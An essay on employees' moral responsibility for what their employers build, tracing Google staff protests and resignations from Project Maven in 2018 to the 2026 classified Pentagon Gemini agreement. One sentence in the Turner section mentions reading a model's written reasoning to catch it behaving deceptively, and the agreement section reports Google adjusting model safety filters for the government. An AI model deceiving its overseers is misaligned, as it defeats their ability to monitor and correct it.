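# Are workers morally responsible for what their employers make? The question and the Google resignations over military and surveillance contracts

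## What it means to be responsible for what an employer makes

Whether employees share moral responsibility for what their employer builds and sells is a question in applied ethics. It can arise in any organisation whose products or decisions injure people, and much of the philosophical work on it concerns governments, oil companies and carmakers. Among software engineers, the dispute is mainly about sales to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. The best-known example is Google, where staff protested against a drone contract in 2018. In October 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had resigned over the company's current military contracts.

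People who argue about such cases all use the word "responsible", but they use it for at least three different things.

### Cause, blame and duty

Sometimes "responsible" means only that a person helped to cause something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but it is doubtful that anyone should blame them. The entry separates this causal responsibility from moral responsibility, which means being open to blame or praise for an act or an outcome. A responsibility can also be a duty. A speaker who calls helping Ukraine a moral responsibility of the United States means that the country ought to help, and is not yet blaming anybody.

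A worker can be responsible in one of these three senses without being responsible in the others. An engineer writes a program that matches faces in holiday photographs, and a year later a police force uses it to pick out demonstrators. She has helped to cause whatever follows, but she may be entirely blameless for it. Once she finds out, she may have a duty to warn someone or help put it right, and others can fairly blame her if she ignores that duty. By contrast, a manager who approved the sale knowing its purpose is still to blame after he retires, although by then he may be able to do little to repair the damage.

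Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors divide responsibility more finely, into five senses, two about the future and three about the past, in a book on large groups reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. One of those three is liability, which someone can bear without being to blame. In a 2006 talk summarised in Federwisch's *The Ethics of Product Usage*, the management scholar Manuel Velasquez pointed out that under strict liability a company can be held liable for injuries to its users that it could not have prevented.

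### The control and knowledge conditions

Philosophers usually require two things for blame besides a causal link. The control condition is that the person acted freely and could have acted otherwise. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Some accounts, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), list three conditions because they count causation separately, but the substance is much the same.

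The knowledge condition is the more complicated of the two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a wall. A treadmill starts, and Mary, who was standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John seems directly blameworthy only if he was aware that he was starting the treadmill with Mary on it, was aware of what made this wrong, could see that she might get hurt, and believed that he had an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he doesn't meet the first requirement.

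Philosophers disagree about how much each requirement demands. Some hold that John must have foreseen the particular kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough that he foresaw harm to somebody. An engineer who expects her software to hurt people, but has no idea whom or how, would meet only the looser standard. Philosophers also disagree about whether blame requires a belief that one is acting wrongly or only awareness of the facts that make the act wrong. Suppose that an army's use of some software is wrong, and that an engineer knows exactly what the army does with it and sincerely approves. She has the awareness but not the belief.

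Most accounts of moral responsibility do not require certainty. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar. The man had no good grounds for believing that it was arsenic, but he was right, and his weak evidence does not excuse him. By the same reasoning, an engineer who correctly believed a rumour about a customer would not be excused because it was only a rumour, although some philosophers insist that a belief must be reasonable to make someone responsible.

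Philosophers disagree about when to blame someone who "should have known." If John works at the gym and threw away the instruction booklet unread, most would say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not fully excuse him. But Michael Zimmerman and others argue that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he was aware that he was doing something wrong when he threw the booklet away. Since people seldom neglect things while aware that it is wrong, this argument would excuse far more of them than we ordinarily do.

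The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that we should not take officials literally when they say "I had no choice". They usually mean that they did not choose the range of options in front of them. Aristotle gave the example of a sea captain who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides, and to judge the decision fairly, we have to establish which alternatives were realistically open. For an employee, these might include asking for other work, objecting or leaving, though how much a person would sacrifice by doing so varies enormously.

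### Justifications and excuses

A person accused of wrongdoing can offer a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong, or an excuse, which removes or reduces the blame for a wrong act. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, illustrates an excuse with Dudley, a grocer. Gangsters threaten to beat him up unless he fires a good employee, Ralph, and hires one of their relatives, and Dudley gives in. On the usual view, he wrongs Ralph, but we would not blame him. If Dudley had instead caught Ralph stealing, he would have had a justification for firing him.

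An engineer who argues that the targeting system she works on shortens a just war is offering a justification. If she says instead that she would have lost her home without the salary, she is offering an excuse and conceding that the work was wrong. If her work is justified, she can continue with a clear conscience, but if she is only excused, she has reason to stop as soon as she no longer needs the salary. Excuses also come in degrees, so hardship may remove only some of the blame.

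Bruno himself argues that the line is less clear than this, using a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first will relieve it, another will cure it completely, and the third will kill the patient, but she cannot tell the last two apart. Plainly she ought to prescribe the first, even though one of the others would work better. So what a person ought to do seems to depend on what they are in a position to know. If so, ignorance can make an act right where we thought it merely excused a wrong one. Bruno makes similar arguments about threats and compulsions.

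This is a problem for the theory of excuses, but it matters less for deciding whom to blame. An engineer who had no way of learning what her code was for is not to blame, however we classify her ignorance.

### The problem of many hands

The examples so far have one person doing one thing, but large organisations seldom work like that. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argues that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and the term now covers companies as well.

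The two common responses are to blame whoever is in charge, which relies on hierarchy, or to blame the whole organisation collectively. Thompson rejected both as distortions of what responsibility means, and argued for looking at each person's causal contribution and at whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. The later *Designing Responsibility* explains that blaming only the organisation makes either all its members equally blameworthy or none of them, whatever each one did.

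An invented case shows why the problem is hard. A company sells camera software that finds wanted people in a crowd. Asha tests it and discovers that it often picks the wrong person in poor light. She writes this down, but as far as she knows, all the customers use it indoors. Ben, who helps customers install the software, knows that a police force is putting it on unlit streets, but he has never seen the test results. Neither of them has any say in what the company ships. Carla could hold the order back, but the form she gets doesn't mention the problem with poor light or the unlit streets. The software then picks out the wrong man, and the police arrest him.

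Asha and Ben each had half of the relevant knowledge but no control over the sale, which Carla controlled without knowing either half. None of them meets both conditions, although together they had everything needed to prevent the arrest. Van de Poel and his co-authors describe this pattern in a passage that appears in Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*. They say that a harm can be foreseeable for a group when none of its members could reasonably have foreseen it alone.

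The example works only if the three were innocently ignorant, which we might well doubt. Perhaps Carla should have asked where the cameras were going. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, has the same reservation about people who design organisations. Those who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those with the power may not have known, "though often they should have known". The problem gets smaller each time we can say that somebody should have known.

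Van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem of many hands more strictly than Thompson does. In their definition, it occurs only when it is reasonable to hold the collective responsible but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible. Thompson's definition also covers cases in which a guilty person exists but is hard to find. These two kinds of case are easy to confuse with each other and with accidents. A teaching example in TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* involves a laboratory researcher, a designer of firefighters' clothing, a fire brigade director and the man who cleans the suits. The suits' new fabric turns out to cause cancer when it comes into contact with detergent, and an employee dies. Unless the people involved could have tested the fabric with detergent, this looks more like bad luck than something the group is to blame for.

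The standard case in software is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found programming errors, poor testing, a bad interface, overconfidence and weak follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. This difficulty does not clear everyone, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

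For such cases, Thompson advises describing the outcome more narrowly. We may find nobody who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but easily find the people who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, an engineer might bear no blame for a war but some blame for shipping a detector she knew was unreliable. Thompson admits that even after we have given each person their share of blame, the damage may be far larger than all the individual faults put together.

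A company's guilt also does not prove that its staff are guilty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes several arrangements that the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished for holding groups responsible. In one, the whole group is punished for what a few members did, as when a navy cancels shore leave for an entire crew. In another, the fault belongs to the group itself and does not pass to its members. So even if a company did wrong by signing a contract, judging its employees requires looking at what each of them did and knew.

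### Dual use, complicity and four jobs

Much of the technology in these disputes is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or surveillance purposes. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, European Union export law applies the term to software as well as hardware and requires a licence to export surveillance tools likely to be used for internal repression. The industry interviewees in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) distinguished dual-use products from those intended specifically for combat, and one of them would probably draw the line at building "things of a uniquely military capability". None regarded the ethics of military AI as an absolute bar to working with the US Department of Defense.

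When someone does harm with a dual-use product, it is usually the customer. A worker who shares responsibility for that harm is complicit. Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, and it comes from contributing to the wrong or participating in it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a contribution count. Velasquez thought it already "a very stretched notion" to hold a company responsible for what buyers do with a sound product, as people sometimes do with gun makers. Blaming an employee of that company stretches the notion further.

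How far it stretches may depend on the job. Imagine four people at one technology company.

The first is an engineer who trains a model to find objects in drone footage. If the footage comes from an air force, she almost certainly knows the general purpose of her work. But she may not know whether analysts use the results to find flood survivors or to choose targets, how often the model makes mistakes in the field, or whether a person checks what it finds. Her responsibility could also depend on whether she asked for the assignment and whether her manager would let her move to another.

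The second maintains general cloud servers that an army, hospitals and shops all rent. He may not know that the army is a customer. If he does, he may still have no idea whether it keeps payroll records or intercepted phone calls on the servers. It also matters whether any of his work is specially for the army, because if none is, he may be unable to stop helping that one customer without stopping his work for all of them.

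The third is a researcher on a civilian project, say weather forecasting, who never works on a military product. If her colleagues reuse her methods in one, we would want to know whether she could have predicted it and whether she had any say. If they don't, her connection to the contract is her job at the company, the money it earns and perhaps the reputation her work lends it.

The fourth is the executive who signs the contract. He can read the terms, refuse them or ask for limits on use, so he has far more control over the sale than the other three. He may know the least of the four about the software's technical failings, but by Thompson's standard that would not automatically excuse him. A person in charge can be responsible for an error he did not foresee if he should have known that errors of that kind were likely. After the sale, though, the executive too may learn very little about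 how the customer uses the software.

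## The Google protests and resignations, 2018 to 2026

Google employs people in all four of these positions. Since 2018, its staff have protested against several of the company's government contracts, and a small number have resigned. Some objected to any military work, and others to a particular customer or the wording of a contract. A few seem to have cared as much about how management treated them as about what the company sold.

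### Project Maven

Project Maven was a pilot programme in which the US Department of Defense used machine learning to analyse drone footage faster. The software labelled objects and people in the images, so analysts had less video to search by eye. Google supplied AI software and technical help.

Many employees first heard about the contract in late February 2018, when word spread inside the company. In May, the technology news site Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had defended the project at a staff meeting. She and others later held several sessions with speakers for and against it. Google said publicly that the software flagged images for a person to review and was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. The company also said it was providing only open-source software. If so, the military could have kept using it even if Google had withdrawn.

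Nearly 4,000 employees signed an internal letter asking Google to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy against future military work. They argued that Google should not be in the business of war, a principle that would rule out much more than drone work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees at the time, so just under one in twenty signed.

About a dozen people resigned, according to Gizmodo, whose reporters had talked to several of them. Some later accounts give a higher number. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

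The employees who resigned wrote accounts of their reasons, which circulated inside the company. Some believed that humans rather than algorithms should be responsible for work that could lead to someone's death, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Others thought that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections, that Google might lose its users' trust, or that it had made political mistakes such as sponsoring the Conservative Political Action Conference. Someone could hold any of these last views and still find Maven morally acceptable, so we should not assume that all dozen left to avoid complicity.

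One of the employees distinguished Google's decisions from their own, saying, "I'm not personally responsible for everything they do", but still felt a responsibility to escalate anything that looked wrong. This employee accepted a duty without admitting blame. Another had objected internally but was not satisfied with that, and said, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave."

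Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, told Fortune in 2019 that people were beginning to say "I don't want to be complicit in this". She thought workers were taking responsibility partly because there were few other checks on the power of technology companies.

### The AI Principles of 2018

During the protests, Google told its staff that it was drafting an ethics policy. One employee complained that the company should have dealt with the ethical questions before it signed the contract. In June 2018, Google announced that it would not renew its work on Maven, and a few days later it published a set of AI Principles. These included a list of four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

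- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone to injure them
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The list was narrower than the letter's signatories had wanted. Google said it would keep working with governments and armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The exclusion for weapons also depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation". It plainly covers a missile guidance system, but it might not cover software that labels objects in drone footage, because that software's purpose is to help analysts understand what they see, even if the air force then attacks what they find.

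Still, the principles affected what Google sold. In October 2018, the company dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so the principles may not have been the only reason.

DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, its co-founder Shane Legg and the Google engineer Jeff Dean were among those who signed a separate pledge in 2018 on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, Alex Turner recalls in his July 2026 essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. Turner also writes that DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014 on an explicit promise that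 its AI would stay out of military use.

### Dragonfly

The next dispute came in August 2018, when The Intercept revealed that Google was working on Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block websites and search terms the Chinese government had banned, including ones about human rights and peaceful protest. Few Google employees had known about it. About 1,400 signed a letter complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work.

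Jack Poulson, a research scientist who worked on Google's search systems, raised his concerns with his managers and then resigned at the end of August. He thought that Dragonfly broke the human rights promise in the AI Principles, which were then less than three months old. He also worried that if Google stored users' data in mainland China, security agencies there could obtain it and use it against activists and journalists. He estimated that about five people, including him, resigned over the project.

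In his resignation letter, Poulson wrote that he wanted to avoid contributing to, or profiting from, the erosion of protections for dissidents. These are different grounds for leaving, because an engineer who avoids contributing to a project by working on something else at the company still draws a salary from the business that runs it.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that Dragonfly was exploratory and not close to launch. In July 2019, a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated it.

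### Project Nimbus and the revision of 2025

In 2021, Google and Amazon Web Services signed a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, called Project Nimbus, to build data centres in the country and provide cloud services to public bodies. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular parts of the government. This matters for the control condition because, if Google's executives came to disapprove of what one Israeli ministry was doing, they had already given up the right to stop serving it.

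People disagree about what the Israeli military gets from Nimbus. A Google spokesperson told Time magazine that the company's work for Israel was not aimed at secret or very sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. But training materials that The Intercept published in 2022 showed that Google offered its full range of cloud AI tools to Israeli state departments, including the Ministry of Defense. The tools could detect faces, track objects and carry out "sentiment analysis", or estimating people's feelings from what they say or how they look. Both accounts can be true, since a ministry may have access to a tool and never use it for weapons or intelligence.

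Breese goes further and writes that the ministry has used the tools to identify and watch Palestinians, citing the New York Times and the Center for Constitutional Rights. But the New York Times report was about Google Photos, a free consumer service that doesn't require a Nimbus contract. The report shows that the Israeli military used a Google product, but not what Nimbus is for.

In October 2025, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported another unusual term of the Nimbus contract, based on leaked documents. If a foreign authority ordered Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data, the companies would use a secret code to alert the Israeli government. By then, employees had been campaigning against Nimbus for years, and Google had dismissed dozens of them after sit-ins at its offices in 2024.

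On 4 February 2025, Google published a new version of its AI Principles that replaced the list of excluded applications with promises of appropriate human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, said he was very disappointed. He speculated that the company feared the Trump administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons.

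Hassabis gave a different explanation when an interviewer asked whether he had compromised on the promise of 2014. He said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted, so AI companies needed to work with governments. He also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms and required the benefits to be substantially greater. Turner does not consider this weighing a principle, because people adopt principles beforehand so that they cannot later reason their way out of them.

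Turner is right that something had changed. Before 2025, an engineer whose manager asked her to work on a weapon could point to a published rule that applied regardless of the benefits. After the revision, she would have to argue that the harms outweighed the benefits, probably with less information than the managers who had approved the project.

### Immigration agencies and the letters of 2026

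In January 2026, officers of the US Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the country's immigration agencies, shot and killed at least two people, including Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, began looking into his employer's dealings with the department. He concluded that Microsoft and Amazon were more heavily involved than Google. But Google sold cloud services to those agencies, and the department's inventory of AI systems listed it as a supplier of generative AI.

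A large staff petition on the subject had already failed to change the company's position. In February, Turner wrote to Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, urging them to stop working with the department, whether directly or through other contractors. He told them he had no problem with Google working for a lawful administration of either party, but he objected to the conduct of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In his view, ICE had gone well beyond its legal mandate by denying people due process and detaining citizens with little legal oversight. None of the three replied.

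Google generally answered this criticism by saying that immigration agents were using cloud services available to any customer. That resembles Velasquez's doubt about blaming a company for what buyers do with a sound product. Turner replied that he had never accused Google of building anything special for ICE; he thought it wrong to serve the agency at all.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to change its contracts with AI companies. In a memo of 9 January, it had given all its AI contractors 180 days to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a product for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February, the Pentagon gave it a few days to drop these restrictions and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it didn't. Anthropic refused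 and later sued the Pentagon. Its competitor OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline.

Turner and a few friends wrote a petition to Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research staff within a day or two. The signatories asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's red lines. Many of them also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries, but they left this out to make the request more likely to succeed. Turner later regretted the omission. In March, Dean and a number of DeepMind employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case.

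Google was still turning down some military work in this period. On 11 February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw internal records showing that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

In April, with a classified contract apparently close, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI work altogether. The request was much broader than February's, since it would have ruled out even harmless uses if they were secret. The practical reason for such a broad refusal is that staff can't check how a customer uses a model on a classified network. Turner signed the letter, although he thought it drew the line in the wrong place.

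### The classified agreement

News that Google had signed the deal came out on 27 April. Google did not announce it to its staff, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at a quarter to midnight. A week later, an anonymous DeepMind researcher said in Fortune (2026) that many colleagues still hadn't heard about it.

Under the agreement, the Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Breese reports that this includes mission planning and weapons targeting. Google must also help adjust the models' safety settings and filters when the government asks. Reuters valued the Pentagon's deals with major AI laboratories at up to $200 million each, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

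A separate clause covers the two uses that had worried employees most, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google and the Pentagon agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", either one. IBTimes UK calls this a bar on such uses, but the wording is weaker than that.

First, contracts normally impose an obligation with "shall not" or "must not", whereas "should not" may express only an expectation. Turner regards the clause as non-binding. Second, the word "domestic" leaves out surveillance of people outside the United States. Third, the clause excludes only autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, and Google and the Pentagon could easily disagree about what is appropriate. If they did, Google could not insist on its own reading, because the agreement gives it no right to control or veto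 lawful operational decisions by the government.

That last term also limits what any Google employee could do. Even the executives, who had the most control over the sale, kept very little of it after they signed.

Google defended the deal as "a responsible approach to supporting national security". It said it was providing its commercial models on industry-standard terms through an API, a software interface that lets the customer send requests to a model. A company can scan such requests for misuse when they pass through its own computers. Turner doubts that Google will be able to do this here. He guesses that the military will run Gemini on computers with no connection back to Google, since it would be unlikely to send details of secret missions to an outside company.

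The researcher who spoke to Fortune worried that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to harm people without enough oversight, when DeepMind's staff had long taken pride in "doing AI for good". This worry about contribution applies to anyone whose work makes Gemini better, even if they never see a military contract. The researcher also said that around a thousand people had by then signed an open letter against military uses of Google's technology.

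### René Mayrhofer and Alex Turner

Far fewer people left than signed. When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the agreement, René Mayrhofer.

Mayrhofer (2026), in *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell*, recalls that Google hired him in 2017 as director of platform security for Android. Donald Trump was already president and Mayrhofer's family had qualms about the move, but he considered Google "a different company" then. TechSpot reports that he calls himself a pacifist and a privacy advocate. In a farewell note to colleagues on 18 May 2026, he wrote that Google's management had lost its moral compass, and he objected to letting the military use the company's AI for any lawful purpose.

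Other complaints went beyond the Pentagon. In eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'*, Mayrhofer accuses management of quietly giving up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI models use so much energy. He also says that top managers made such decisions with no debate inside the company. On military work his position is absolute, and he says he neither can nor will be involved with "proactively harming people." A stricter clause on autonomous weapons would probably not have kept him at Google, because as a pacifist he objects to offensive warfare even when a human picks every target.

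Mayrhofer's job was to protect phones from attackers, which is far removed from military AI. If he was involved in harming people, it was mainly because he worked for the company. Only some theories of complicity count that as involvement.

Turner's objection was much narrower. Before the deal, he had used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal for military contracts that Google could accept. It contained two restrictions:

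- **Human control over force.** Nobody could use the company's AI in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. A neutral auditor would verify this.
- **No untargeted profiling.** Nobody could use the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already identified subjects of an investigation. This would apply to people of every nationality.

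The proposal allowed logistics, research and defences against incoming missiles. It also allowed intelligence analysis that respected the restriction on profiling. Seven senior employees would review contracts, and if management overruled them, the company's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they had not done so when Google signed.

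Turner left because the Pentagon contract had no binding limits, and he might have accepted one that did. He also feared that the military would have no trained staff reading the reasoning an AI model writes out before it answers, which is one way to catch it behaving deceptively. When he learned of the deal, he found he could no longer work. "My brain said 'no,'" he writes. He says he would otherwise have stayed only a few more months, because he was already wondering whether he could do better safety research elsewhere.

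Turner was angriest with colleagues who had signed the 2018 pledge and stayed. He thought they should explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer held to it, or quit. His account of their behaviour is one-sided, as he partly acknowledges. He declines to quote private conversations, including his lunch with Dean in March, and warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions. He believes that Dean never threatened to resign, but he infers this from how weak the final contract was.

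Dean did leave a few weeks later. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, reports that on 5 August Dean and three other well-known researchers announced they were leaving to found a startup called Discovery Loop, while Hassabis was handing over the leadership of DeepMind. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) adds that Dean had spent 27 years at Google, and that some DeepMind employees saw the changes as a further weakening of their once-independent unit. Dean's departure took him out of the company that signed the deal, but leaving to start a business is not resigning in protest, so he does not belong on the list of people who quit over it.

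### Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori

On 28 April, as soon as news of the agreement broke, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of his position and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day. He called the deal a "worst-case version" of what employees had feared, and thought it clearly violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil".

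Kirsch stayed for several months after writing this and left in October. In his April posts, he explained what he disliked about the agreement, but those objections may not be his reasons for leaving. His shame also doesn't show that he thought he was guilty, since people can be ashamed of a family or a country without believing that they have done anything wrong themselves.

Liguori's path was longer, and the Pentagon became a factor only late. She joined DeepMind in May 2023, knowing "nothing" about Project Nimbus, and worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. She was on maternity leave during the war in Gaza, and told Breese she had watched what she called a genocide "knowing that my company was complicit". When she returned to work in August 2025, she wrote to ask her immediate colleagues how they could do "AI for good" and not even talk about Nimbus.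 A senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

She was also one of the more than 600 people who signed the April letter to Pichai. The day after the Pentagon agreement became public, Biddle reports, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

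Liguori never built anything for an army, but she didn't think this made her blameless. She called her work on power grids "building the nice face of the devil". On this view, a researcher on a beneficial project helps a company's military business by making the company look good. It is hard to say how much a single energy project improves Google's reputation, and nobody in these reports has tried to measure it. But she accused herself of hypocrisy, and the fact that her team talked about its good works while keeping quiet about the contracts is enough to support that charge.

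Her objection also went further than Turner's. In her resignation letter, she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would do society more good than harm. She could imagine a world in which AI cut waste and protected ecosystems, but thought that racing to deploy general-purpose AI in today's world would be "a net evil". Turner wanted to keep working on AI safety and had drafted terms on which Google could sell to the military. No such terms would have met Liguori's objection, because she had come to oppose the technology itself as well as its sale to the military.

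Liguori risked a lawsuit by speaking to reporters because she had agreed to a lifetime non-disparagement clause, which barred her from criticising Google even after she left. In early November, a Google executive told the company's UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees. In an interview published on 9 November, Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), Liguori discussed the company's military contracts and why she thinks it is important for employees to speak up.

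## The case that the worker does no wrong

Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori left Google because they did not want to take part in something they thought was wrong. Most of their colleagues stayed. Some presumably needed the salary or hoped to change the company from inside, but others may believe they have done nothing that needs an excuse.

A worker can argue that she does no wrong because the harm is somebody else's doing, since executives choose the customers and governments choose the wars. Or she can argue that the work is right, so nobody does wrong by doing it. The two defences don't fit together very well, because if she is too remote from an air strike to share the blame for the people it kills, she is probably too remote to take credit for the lives it saves.

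### Roles and orders

In *Individual Responsibility for Collective Action* (2020), Michael Skerker, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, compares two mechanics to show how a person's role limits their responsibility. Archer repairs trucks for a militia, which he joined to help wipe out rival tribes. Baker services four helicopters on an aircraft carrier. His country is fighting an unjust war against one neighbour while keeping the peace in another, and nobody tells him where the helicopters are going. One day, one helicopter attacks enemy troops, one bombs a hospital, one supports soldiers protecting villagers, and one stays behind for lack of spare parts.

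Skerker compares Archer, who fixes engines for a genocidal militia, with Baker, who fixes them for a navy. Skerker holds Archer fully responsible for the genocide but Baker, ordinarily, only for his repairs. The militia is a "goal-oriented collective", a group that people join because they want a particular thing done. Archer might have been given a machete instead if the militia had already had enough mechanics. A navy is an organisation, with permanent roles that different people fill in turn. The president intends to defeat the enemy, so an admiral intends to move some ships, and Baker intends to tighten a bolt only because his chief told him to.

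Companies work in much the same way. In Skerker's commercial example, a planning team decides to produce a new model by the third quarter, and each employee receives a smaller task as a result. An engineer whose manager asks her to make Gemini better at reading images could therefore say that she is improving a product and that others decide how the Pentagon uses it.

Much of this defence depends on Baker's ignorance. Suppose somebody tells him that the helicopter he is about to service will bomb a hospital. If he wants that to happen and does the repair to help, Skerker considers him as responsible as the other crew members who know. If he is appalled and does the repair anyway, the answer is less clear. Skerker (2013) writes in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations* that a member who learns of his organisation's unjust actions becomes culpable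 if he keeps contributing instead of resigning. But in his conclusion he seems to clear members who don't intend the collective action, even if they know about it. The two statements are compatible if a reluctant mechanic is to blame for continuing to help, but not for the whole bombing. Many of the Google employees who signed letters and stayed are in roughly the reluctant mechanic's position, since they know the contract's general outline and wish it didn't exist.

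Skerker also thinks that, unless an organisation's usual activity is immoral in itself, a member is responsible only if he knows specifically what he is helping to do. Knowing that he is helping with air strikes isn't enough. He must know which one, such as the bombing of a particular munitions plant. Hardly anyone at Google could learn that much about work on a classified network. By this standard, the more secretive a customer is, the less its suppliers' staff have to answer for, which is an odd result. If an engineer knew that one strike in ten hit a hospital, she would not seem innocent merely because she couldn't tell which strikes would do so.

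Skerker's solution is to put more weight on the decision to join. Before entering a large organisation at a low rank, a recruit should ask whether she can reasonably believe that its aims and roles are good. Anyone who joined Google between mid-2018 and early 2025 had a decent reason to believe so, because the company had published a promise not to build weapons. Google has since dropped the promise, so a worker's sound decision to join in 2019 doesn't settle whether she should still work there.

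The comparison with the navy is weakest on compulsion. Baker's superiors impose their intentions on him, and a sailor who disobeys a lawful order can go to prison. An engineer who turns down a project may lose her job, which can be a serious loss, but she is still much freer than Baker.

Skerker's argument is a much weaker defense for executives, because they have more discretion. He argues that a leader who gives vague orders is nearly as culpable as the subordinates who commit abuses in carrying them out, since part of a leader's job is to keep subordinates within decent limits. The Pentagon is not Google's subordinate, but an executive who signs away any say over how a customer uses a product has also failed to set limits.

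Skerker would judge a general by comparison with other generals, to see what the individual added to the role. This method works badly when most people in the role make the same choice. Fortune notes that OpenAI and xAI had agreed to classified military use before Google did, so by this comparison Google's executives would look fairly ordinary. Skerker treats the question of whether the role itself is morally acceptable separately.

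Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* cites a DeepMind researcher who said that senior management had repeatedly insisted the company wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, and had urged employees to trust its leaders. Deferring to people who have more information is often sensible, but these managers had been wrong about the very thing that worried their staff, so employees had less reason to trust their next assurance. The signatories of the April letter to Pichai took the opposite view to deference, writing that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility", according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* (2026).

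### The company as an agent

If the engineer isn't responsible for what her company does, perhaps the company itself is. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation can have intentions of its own. Its internal decision structure, meaning its procedures and lines of authority, turns the acts of many people into one policy, which may differ from what any of them wanted. Skerker accepts this idea but doesn't think it makes companies people with urges and emotions, and he is happy for others to call a corporate intention a policy.

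In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit support a similar view with a puzzle about voting. In an invented case of the same kind, a company will sell a surveillance tool only if the customer is acting lawfully, the tool is accurate, and trained people will check its results. The company's three directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Lawful customer? | Accurate tool? | Human checks? | Should we sell? |
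|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
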